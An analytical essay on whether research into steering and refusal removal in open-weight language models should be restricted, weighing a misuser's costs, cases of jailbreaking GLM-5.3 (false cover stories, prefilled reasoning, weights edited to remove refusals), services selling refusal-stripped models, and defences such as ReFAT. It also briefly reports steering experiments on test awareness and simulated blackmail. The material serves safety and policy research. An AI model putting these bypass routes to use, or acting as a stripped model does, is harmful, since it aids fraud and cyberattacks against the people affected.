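In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learn which part of a steering vector damages refusals and remove only that part. Their method, CAST, is unrelated to the IBM demonstration of the same name. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged across three steered traits and seven attack scenarios.

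| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept an average of 88% of the intended effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly over 100% on the other two. They also added few mistaken refusals.

Both methods help someone who wants to keep a model's refusals, but neither stops a person from using the original vector. Passing the usual tests may also not be enough to show that steering is reliable. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) found that steering to reduce excessive refusals looked sound on standard checks but consistently failed once conditions shifted.

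### Could anyone publish a one-way method?

A method that could strengthen refusals but not weaken them would remove much of the case for restriction. In the toy model this is impossible. A steering vector $v$ applied with strength $\alpha$ changes the refusal score by

$$\Delta s = \alpha \, (v \cdot r)$$

where $v \cdot r$ is the overlap between the vector and the refusal direction. If the overlap is zero, the vector cannot weaken refusals, but it cannot strengthen them either. Any other overlap allows both.

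Real models don't follow this rule exactly. The vectors that Li and Kasneci cleaned are the closest to one-way in these studies. On Qwen 2.5 7B, they made jailbreaks less successful in five of the seven attack scenarios whether the strength was positive or negative. Across all three models and every strength tested, the cleaned vectors raised attack success by at most 4.6 points above the unsteered level, while the original vectors raised it by up to 47.7.

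This is still far from a method that can strengthen refusals but not weaken them. These vectors steer traits such as power-seeking, and any benefit to refusals is a by-product. Each was also cleaned for a particular model and tested over a limited range of strengths. More importantly, only the finished data files are safe to share here. The software that produces them has to identify which part of a vector weakens refusals, and anyone running it can see the result. A researcher could publish the files and withhold the software, but then others could not check the work or apply it to a new model.

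A library could instead block negative strengths. This would achieve very little, because users can edit open-source code, and it would prevent ordinary uses such as making a model less sycophantic. A company could keep the model on its own servers and offer customers a menu of approved concepts, which would at least stop them from editing the code. But Korznikov and colleagues report that a harmless-looking feature, applied through a public API, broke the refusals of a production model, so the company would need to test the menu too. Offering a hosted service is also not the same as publishing a toolkit.

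The most promising option may be to avoid steering altogether. Bosco and Srinivasan built a defence that steers the model only when a detector judges a prompt harmful. They compared it with a much simpler rule, under which the same detector triggers a fixed refusal message, and the simple rule worked just as well. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the simple rule wrongly refused 47.5% and the steering version 46.3%, so neither was very good at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that amplifying the direction that best detected harm did not control refusal.

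A published detector would therefore be much closer to a one-way tool than a steering library is. But it would have only one use, so it could not adjust a model's tone or help a researcher find out what causes a behaviour. Users could also switch it off, as with any filter.

### What reversibility says about publication

General methods for strengthening refusals can usually weaken them as well. The exceptions are tools that don't steer and particular vectors. But this alone doesn't show that publishing such methods causes much harm, which depends on whether publication gives someone an ability they would otherwise lack.

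Fine-tuning can also be used both to teach refusals and to remove them. If reversibility were enough to justify restriction, it would justify restricting research on fine-tuning and much of the rest of machine learning. It has also been public since 2024 that refusal directions can be used to weaken refusals, so a new paper on strengthening them does not reveal anything new just because its method is reversible. It might still reveal a more effective direction or extend the technique to models where it did not work before.

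Bosco and Srinivasan concede that their results could help people who already hold a model's weights and want to redistribute it without refusals. They argue that the added risk is "real but narrower than it first appears", because effective methods for removing refusals already exist for transformers, which leaves newer architectures as the main concern. They don't measure how much time or skill their method would save, so this is their own judgement, and they have an interest in publishing. But they are right to consider how much risk their work adds, and a general warning about reversed signs leaves that out.

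Wider use of steering toolkits probably means more models with unintentionally weakened refusals, which counts somewhat against distributing the toolkits freely. But developers can only guard against this problem if they know about it, and restrictions on steering research could easily have covered the papers that discovered it. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and testing the steered model for safety before deployment, and again whenever the vector or its strength changes.

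Such side effects also make exemptions harder to write. A rule might restrict vectors for removing refusals and exempt those for formatting or tone, but the JSON vector would qualify for the exemption and still weaken refusals. A regulator would have to test each vector's effects on each model.

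## How much the toolkits add to what a misuser can already do

The marginal effect of a steering toolkit is the expected harm if someone publishes it minus the expected harm if nobody does:

$$M = E[H_{\text{published}}] - E[H_{\text{unpublished}}]$$

$H$ is the harm people do with open-weight models over some period, say a year, and $E$ is its expected value, an average over the ways that year might go. Nobody has measured either term, but researchers have measured several things that affect the difference, including how often cheaper methods already work, what it costs to edit a large model, and what the model can do once it stops refusing.

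### A misuser's costs

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime needs the weights, enough computing power, some skill and some time. They may also have to accept worse answers, because some ways of getting past refusals reduce quality. The table leaves out the weights, since open weights are free to download, and puts a dollar value on everything else for an imaginary fraudster who wants to use a large open model. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

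| Route | Computing | Skill | Time | Lost quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the original model | $300 | $50 | $200 | $150 | $700 |
| Retrain it | $800 | $1,000 | $400 | $200 | $2,400 |
| Edit it with a toolkit | $500 | $200 | $100 | $50 | $850 |
| Download a modified model | $300 | $50 | $20 | $80 | $450 |
| Pay for a hosted modified model | $200 | $0 | $10 | $90 | $300 |

This fraudster would pay for the hosted model and never use a toolkit. But the last two routes exist only because somebody edited or retrained the model first, perhaps using a toolkit. If nobody supplied modified models, the cheapest route would be prompting, and the fraudster's cost would rise from $300 to $700.

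Suppose that 1,000 people are tempted to do harm, and that modified models lower the cost of doing it from $700 to $300. 250 of them would go ahead at the higher cost and 400 at the lower one, and each who does causes $5,000 of harm on average. Expected harm is then $1.25 million without modified models and $2 million with them. If nobody could have made modified models without the toolkit, the toolkit adds $750,000 of expected harm. If there is a 90% chance that someone would have made them anyway, by retraining or by writing code from a published paper, it adds $75,000.

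So the answer depends much more on whether a few skilled people need the toolkit than on whether the fraudster does. The example also assumes that everyone would do equal harm. People who give up over an extra $400 are probably less committed than the rest, which would make the true effect smaller. But the effect could be much larger if even one of them wanted help with a biological weapon.

### The substitutes

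Prompting requires no change to the model and sometimes works on closed models too. A prompt that works today on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model will keep working on that copy. But a prompt may fail on some requests or partway through a long job, and then the user has to find another.

Retraining needs no steering method, but it does need example data and more computing than direct editing. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has published software that applies both methods to the same models. Using this software, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that editing out refusals harmed the quality of harmless answers less than retraining did. Editing also needed less computing, since it involves no training. These savings are probably the clearest contribution that steering research has made to refusal removal.

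Downloading a modified model takes hardly any skill, though the user has to trust a stranger's file and find a machine that can run it. Paying for a hosted model removes the need for that machine, but it creates a payment record and exposes the user's requests to the hosting company, so a careful criminal might prefer a private copy.

Toolkits probably add almost nothing to what governments can already do. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that evaluated its models' cyber capabilities, discusses how states could further train open models such as GLM and Kimi and turn them into weapons. An agency that can do that can also remove refusals without a published toolkit.

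### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In September 2026 Anthropic's researchers tested three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated settings. That range could support quite different conclusions about toolkits, depending on which technique produced which figure.

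Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports success rates for three methods. Prompting alone, with a false cover story, worked 64% of the time. Writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time, and using a copy whose weights the researchers had edited to remove refusals worked 100% of the time.

A person who runs GLM-5.3 on their own hardware can use the second technique without any steering software. Editing the weights raised the success rate by only 8 percentage points over that technique. Vonk reports 50 runs per variant, which would make the difference 46 successes against 50, small enough to be chance. The gain over the cover story was larger, at 36 points, but a misuser can try the cover story more than once. If each try had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 95% of the time. The real figure is probably lower,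 because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again.

Editing made a much bigger difference when the request wasn't disguised. Before the edit, the model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 2% to 12%, with no drop in its performance on science questions. So the edit helps most when a user asks bluntly and doesn't know how to get round a refusal. It may also help with long tasks, where one refusal can stop the work. If a model has a 95% chance of cooperating at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 steps without refusing. At 99% per step, the chance is about 60%.

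Anthropic's edit took about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, which costs roughly $4,400. The researchers estimated that a team that had done this before would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Experience therefore saves roughly $3,200 in computing, and experience is part of what a good toolkit provides. This figure excludes the cost of skilled staff, which could easily be larger.

These sums are small next to the cost of using such a model heavily, so anyone who can afford to run one for long can probably afford to edit it too. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Vonk notes that it needs data-centre hardware.

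Fasano and colleagues also report that none of these attacks succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. But only the cover story was a real test of those models because, as Vonk points out, Anthropic's interface doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning, and customers have no access to the weights. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of a developer keeping a model on its own servers.

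### Models that rarely refuse in the first place

If a model already helps with an attack, a tool that removes its refusals adds nothing. Several evaluators have found something close to this with recent open models.

The security company Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios in simulated networks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Anthropic, by contrast, found that the unedited model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. The results probably differ because a technical task in a test network looks like ordinary security work.

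The previous model, GLM-5.2, behaved similarly. The French safety organisation SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some requests but allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

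*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that safeguards barely affected its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. FAR.AI tested the same model on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber and terrorism-related requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

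A GuidePoint Security consultant said in Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's limits. Some needed only a flimsy excuse about protecting a company.

For these models, then, steering toolkits probably add little to what a misuser can do, because the models' refusals are already weak. Developers could change that. If a future open model's refusals reliably withstood prompting but could still be edited out, editing software would help a misuser much more. Better refusal training could therefore increase how much the toolkits add, unless it also made the refusals harder to edit out.

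### Modified models and a paid service

The worked example depended on whether somebody would supply modified models if no toolkit were published. Casper and colleagues reported thousands of fine-tuned models, which suggests that many people would, because fine-tuning doesn't require steering software.

Such totals are a poor guide to harm. A single edited model can appear many times on a hosting site because people repost it in compressed forms that run on smaller machines. Download totals can also be inflated, since one person may fetch a file repeatedly and an automated system may fetch it thousands of times. Neither number measures how many users wanted the model for something harmful, or how many of them would have settled for the original.

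How quickly modified versions appear is more informative. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, by its own account, held back the weights for two weeks. Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of the weights' release. One of the first came from Abliteration.ai, which announced its model on 31 August, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report from Taiwan. If Z.ai did wait two weeks, Abliteration.ai needed only about three days.

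The company says it removed the refusals by editing the weights and preserved the original model's reasoning and programming abilities. Ejaaz Ahamadeen, an investor who hosts an AI podcast, warned that this could create a grey market where companies get "jailbroken" models.

Abliteration.ai's customers gain little from having a toolkit, because the company has already done the work. But the company used a technique from published research, so some of any harm its customers do should be counted as an effect of publication. How much depends on whether the company could have managed without ready-made software. A firm that could edit and host a 320-billion-parameter model within days almost certainly could have written its own from the 2024 paper on refusal directions. Hobbyists who edit small models are more likely to depend on a finished tool.

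### The safety gap

So far the question has been how easily people can get past refusals. The harm also depends on what the model can do once it complies. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the safety gap. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$D = a \times c$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and $c$ is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is $D$ after removal minus $D$ before.

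They measured this in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. To test compliance, they wrote 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks, and published the questions without answers. The gap grew with model size. In the Llama family, larger models scored higher on hazardous biology, and the stripped versions complied with dangerous requests far more often than the originals.

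Under the formula, the gap would widen as models become larger and more accurate, even if refusals were equally strong at every size. Suppose removal raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both a small model and a large one. If the small model answers 40% of the hazardous questions correctly and the large one answers 80%, their gaps are $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ and $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. These numbers are also illustrative, but the pattern matches the one Dombrowski and colleagues found. It supports the argument that removal tools become more dangerous as models improve.

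The measure is a multiple-choice test, so a model may score well without being able to give usable instructions, and a model that knows nothing will still guess some answers correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues say they would have preferred realistic questions with expert answers, but no such benchmark existed and publishing one could be dangerous. A high score also doesn't show that a person could carry out the instructions, which may require materials, equipment and laboratory experience.

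The safety gap compares a model that refuses with one that doesn't, regardless of who removed the refusals or how, so it doesn't measure what a steering toolkit adds. The Llama result that FAR.AI features most prominently comes from retraining. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the project's summary, reports that the software didn't yet include activation steering. The gap is best read as an upper limit on how much dangerous capability a removal tool could unlock in a particular model, and a misuser may be able to get most of that capability in other ways.

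Existing tools are also limited in the size of model they can handle. FAR.AI's software can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end processors, but it doesn't support spreading the work over several machines. GLM-5.3 is slightly too big for it, and Kimi K3 is far too big. A misuser would still have to do some engineering to remove safeguards from the most capable open models, so a toolkit that did this engineering for them would add more to what they can do than a toolkit for small models would.

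### How far open models trail closed ones

Another way to judge what a stripped model offers is to compare it with the best closed models. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher one comes from longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so neither figure directly measures how well the model would do against a well-protected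 company.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the sharp jump in capability shown by two closed models in April 2026. The open model GLM-5.3 came close on at least one measure soon afterwards. On a test of building complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fasano and colleagues counted 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models. Anthropic had made Mythos Preview available only to trusted defenders because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

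In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. Vonk reports that CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on the same exploit benchmark, against 100% for the best American result. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so their scores aren't comparable. Both organisations tested the American models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

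A misuser chooses between an open model stripped of its safeguards and a closed model that refuses, watches for abuse and may ban them. Even if the open model is months behind, it may be the most capable one they can use for an attack, which would make the lag less reassuring. The open model can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with either of the two Claude models it used for comparison.

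The lag gives defenders some time. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. After a smaller version of GLM-5.3 was released, the programmer jyn argued in *a year to fix security* that this head start was running out, and that finding flaws had become easier than getting the repairs installed. If that is right, the harm from a model stripped of its refusals depends partly on how many systems remain unrepaired when it becomes available. Delaying refusal removal by even a few weeks could then have some value, though less than it would if prompting did not already work so well.

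### The record of real attacks

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after the release of its weights. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), he thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The argument has some force. Warnings about GLM-5.3 had been severe, modified versions were easy to find, and attackers had a strong incentive to act before companies repaired their systems. But a month is short, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. If criminals had carried out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3, and investigators had a 5% chance of publicly tracing each one to the model, the chance that they would have traced none is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the chance of tracing each attack were 50%, the chance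 of tracing none would be about 0.1%.

For open models the true chance is probably nearer the low figure. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two cases of AI-assisted hacking that Anthropic had documented. Both involved Anthropic's own Claude models, whose use it can monitor. An attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.3 leaves no usage record for a company to check, so the public evidence will tend to overstate the role of closed models relative to open ones.

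Later in October, researchers disclosed a run of critical flaws, including the PHP ones, and people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described this as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He also took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. Disclosures usually come from people trying to get flaws fixed, so these events are better evidence that AI has made flaws easier to find than that criminals have used stripped models to exploit them.

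A real attack became public in the same month, the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert cautioned against reading much into it, because cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts long before capable AI. What is known about the method also doesn't suggest that the attackers used refusal removal. The security executive Ori Segal told the Jerusalem Post that they hijacked Binance's own AI tool, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).

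Skill may still limit what most criminals can do with these models. The GuidePoint consultant told Axios in June that much of the AI-written attack code found in the wild was not very good, and that criminals were not yet skilled enough with AI to do what they wanted. Saxe expects this to change, because models at GLM-5.2's level can carry out many steps of an intrusion with only occasional checks by a person. Anthropic's tests offer some support for this. Over a day, with less than an hour of supervision from one researcher, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack. However, the researcher was a specialist who knew what to ask for.

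Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would not show that a steering toolkit had contributed. The attacker might have given the original model a cover story, or met no refusal at all, as Irregular did. If investigators seized the attacker's copy, they could compare its weights with the public release to see whether anyone had altered them. They would still need to find out who made the changes and whether that person used published software.

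## What safety research would lose

Arditi and colleagues published their finding about refusal directions in June 2024, and by September other researchers had used it to build a defence. Restricting such findings would have delayed or prevented this work, so how well such defences perform is one measure of what safety research would lose under a restriction.

Some of that performance should not count as a benefit of publication, because a defence against refusal removal is of little use if nobody knows how to remove refusals. That part of the benefit only offsets harm that publication made easier. Protection against ordinary jailbreaks counts in full, and so does protection against people who would have discovered the technique privately.

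### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compared how four kinds of jailbreak prompt change a model's activations. All four pushed the activations away from refusal, along the direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. When the researchers restored the refusal signal to its usual level, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction therefore imitates a jailbreak and takes little computation, and the researchers used it to simulate jailbreaks during training.

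ReFAT fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. For some of the harmful requests, the software removes the refusal direction while the model is running and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model's refusals then depend on other signals too. Because training changes the model, the software recalculates the direction every four steps.

With the direction removed, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of harmful requests before ReFAT and 10.4% after. The rate fell from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B and from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered Llama 3's rate only to 50.8%.

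ReFAT also helped against attackers who can only send prompts. One automated jailbreak, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request until it works, succeeded 29.9% of the time against the original Llama 3 and 11.5% after ReFAT. This is the clearest case where the benefit of publication goes beyond offsetting its harm. Some jailbreaks still got through, especially ones that made the model answer in another language or in slang.

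### Longer refusals and safer pretraining

Most models refuse in similar short phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this sameness concentrates refusal in one direction and makes it easy to remove. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline, and explain why. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary exchanges to keep the models useful.

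After an attempt to remove their refusal behavior, the defended models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of harmful requests, while ordinary versions refused 13.6% to 20.7%. The attempt also did more damage to the defended models than to the ordinary ones. In the defended Llama 2 7B, the share of coherent replies fell from 100% to 89.1%, so an attacker would also get a less useful model. But the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tried only one kind of attack.

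In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) used refusal removal to test safety measures applied during pretraining. An earlier project had released several versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model, each pretrained with a different mix of these measures. They included filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material, tagging harmful passages and adding examples of refusals. The version with all four measures lost the fewest refusals, while versions with only filtering, or filtering and rewriting, lost many. The results are useful to developers, but they rest on 50 harmful prompts per model and have no error bars.

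Safer pretraining can make models harder to jailbreak, but it can also make them refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular safety reflections to pretraining cut one jailbreak's success rate from 9.89% to 1.01%, before any fine-tuning. It also describes an earlier model, SafeLM, that declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate".

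### What other laboratories found

Later tests of ReFAT were much less favourable. The first three rows of the table show the share of harmful requests the model answered, and the last two show an average harm score from 0 to 1.

| Tested by | Model | Attack | Without ReFAT | With ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Direction removed | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| Carnegie Mellon | Llama 3 8B | Direction removed | 85.1% | 4.4% |
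| Carnegie Mellon | Llama 3 8B | Heretic | 88.7% | 85.3% |
| J.P. Morgan | Qwen 2.5 7B | Direction removed | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| J.P. Morgan | Qwen 2.5 7B | Heretic | 0.85 | 0.85 |

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), the source of the Carnegie Mellon figures, confirms that ReFAT resists the attack it trains against but reports that Heretic defeated it almost completely. ReFAT also made the model too cautious, reducing the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests it answered from 94.8% to 60.4%. Yu and colleagues, however, had measured a 97.6% answer rate on a smaller set.

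One defence plants a decoy signal for removal software to find and delete. It cut the rate of harmful answers from 85.1% to 1.8% under the simple attack and from 88.7% to 18% under Heretic, and takes about two minutes to apply on one graphics processor. But an attacker who repeated the search several times eventually got harmful answers to 65% of requests, and the best rival defence still let through 58%.

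The J.P. Morgan figures come from Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, who retrained seven defences on eight models and tried five attacks on each. They combined harm, answer quality and retained knowledge into one score, and ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the eight. Their own defence, which makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction, had the best average score on all eight. That ranking deserves some caution because they designed both the scoring and the winning defence, the attacks used prompts that largely overlapped with its training data, and they ran rival methods at default settings. Tuning the settings improved most of the methods they tried, by up to 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

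Neither team tested attackers who fine-tune the model. In a comparison of nine types of attack on 21 models, which FAR.AI lists under *All Publications*, a form of fine-tuning was generally the most severe. So defences built from refusal research would probably stop many people who depend on ready-made editing tools, but not a skilled team.

Both teams used Heretic as a test. Without it, ReFAT would have looked like a strong defence in the Carnegie Mellon results. If Heretic were restricted now, defenders would still have to prepare for existing copies. Supporters of restriction can fairly argue, though, that restricting a tool before its release would leave defenders with less need to test against it.

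### Results of conditional steering

Lee and colleagues also used conditional steering to make OLMo, an open research model, refuse only chosen kinds of request. Its refusal rate rose from 53.1% to 86.2% on harmful requests and from 5.2% to 6.0% on harmless ones. Without steering, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had much more safety training, refused 76.2% of the same harmful requests.

Confining a model to a single topic worked even against requests on topics not in the training data, such as gambling and malware, and in most categories it worked better than instructing the model. It was more effective for distinctive topics like hate speech than for legal opinions, which overlap with many other topics. Rules that added some refusals while removing others tended to interfere with each other.

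Most of these experiments take less than an hour to repeat, so a hospital or a small charity could adapt a model this way without paying for retraining. The loss might still be modest for an organisation that only wants to block certain requests, since Bosco and Srinivasan found that a detector with a fixed refusal message can do that equally well. But their study also shows that refusal research can improve the detector. When there were few labelled examples for a new kind of model, a direction carried over from an older one raised the share of harmful prompts caught by 11.4 percentage points, at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

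### Why outside researchers need weights

AISI, which tests models for the British government, writes that some safety research, including part of its Model Transparency team's work, needs access to model weights. It also values open models because a provider cannot change or withdraw them. A researcher who finds something odd in a hosted model may be unable to check it a year later if the company has replaced the model.

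Anthropic used steering to suppress a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested, to see whether the model would then behave worse. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, reports that AISI repeated the experiment on the open-weight model GLM-5. Steering vectors built from unrelated material, such as where to place books, changed the rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario as much as the intended vectors did. If this is right, the original kind of test may partly measure the disturbance from steering itself. AISI needed both a published method and a model that outsiders could edit to find this out.

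This kind of check isn't possible on closed models. Agnihotri and colleagues could not try refusal removal on ChatGPT-5 or Gemini 2.5, so they say it is unknown how vulnerable those models would be under comparable conditions.

AISI's needs are stronger evidence for access to weights than for unrestricted publication, because a government institute would be among the first to get access under any scheme. But its researchers do publish. For one study of misaligned behaviour, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the same team put their code on GitHub and their model checkpoints and data on Hugging Face.

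### How unreliable steering is

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the loss would be small, because steering may not be a very good way to align a model. AISI itself gives this view some support when it writes, in its Alignment Project's list of research problems, that of the methods for changing a model's internal representations, "none have yet been shown to be a reliable, central technique".

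*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts for each. Another model rated how strongly the replies showed the intended behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
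| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering roughly matched prompting on general dispositions and did much worse where the model needed particular knowledge. It also damaged the replies, which averaged 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88. These averages may exaggerate the damage, since Bas and Novak tried a wide range of steering strengths and quality collapsed at the highest ones. But they also found no simple way to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no relation to success.

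Sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations into recognisable features, had looked like a more precise way to steer models. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that even simple baselines outperformed them. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this, finding that autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, when labelled data was used to choose the features. But needing labels makes the technique less attractive, because part of its appeal was finding useful features without them.

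*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strengthening refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several unrelated tests, even when the inputs were safe.

The sceptic is probably right that few companies should rely on steering as their main safeguard, but this doesn't show that restricting the research would do little harm. ReFAT and the longer refusals use knowledge of how refusal works to train the model differently, rather than steering the finished model. The GLM-5 result is valuable because it exposes a weakness in steering. Bas and Novak also found that misaligned traits such as power-seeking and sycophancy were among the easiest to amplify. A safety researcher may want to produce such behaviour to study it, even if nobody would want it in a product.

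The sceptic's argument that steering is too unreliable to be worth protecting also weakens the case for restriction, because the same unreliability would make most steering not worth controlling. The main exception is refusal removal, which is also the focus of most published defences.

### Vetted access

A government could restrict publication and still let approved researchers use the methods. AISI, IBM and Meta would presumably qualify, and so would Carnegie Mellon and J.P. Morgan, whose researchers exposed the weaknesses of ReFAT. If so, most of the work described above could have continued.

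The scheme would have to give researchers their own copies of a model's weights, because testing Heretic or retraining a model with ReFAT requires changing them. A hosted research service could let approved users read and change a model's activations, which is enough for conditional steering but not for this other work. The provider could also withdraw a model, and researchers would lose the stable base that AISI values.

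Students, short-term fellows and independent programmers would find it hardest to pass vetting. Bas carried out the multi-behaviour study as a fellow while at Minerva University, without a large laboratory. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, would probably not pass, yet two groups now use the tool to check their defences. Nationality could also matter, because an American or British scheme would have to decide whether to trust Abu Shairah and colleagues, who work in Saudi Arabia, and Bosco and Srinivasan, who work in India.

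The cost of this research currently keeps few people out. Muhamed and colleagues put one ReFAT training run on a model of 8 or 9 billion parameters at about 8 hours on one A100 processor. That would cost $16 at $2 an hour, roughly the rate behind Anthropic's cost estimates for GLM-5.3. Agnihotri and colleagues paid $5.07 to have ChatGPT-5 judge 2,000 replies. A study on the scale of Brugere and colleagues', with seven defences, eight models and three training runs for each pair, would need 168 runs. Muhamed and colleagues give 1 to 15 hours per run for trained defences, so the training would cost between about $340 and $5,000 at the same hourly rate. Attacks, tuning and staff time would add to this, and the largest models would cost much more.

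Under a vetting scheme, a researcher would also have to write an application, wait for a decision and perhaps work on approved machines. These steps might be tolerable for a two-year project, but they would discourage someone who wants to spend an afternoon and $16 checking a surprising result. Replication would be discouraged most, since it brings little prestige and researchers often do it on the side.

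Researchers already hold some things back without a licensing scheme. Brugere and colleagues published their method and results but released no defended or attacked models. They acknowledged that their list of failed defences has some value to an attacker choosing a target, but thought it worse to let developers rely on defences that don't work. Anyone who wants to check their results has to retrain the models, which takes time but doesn't require anyone's permission.

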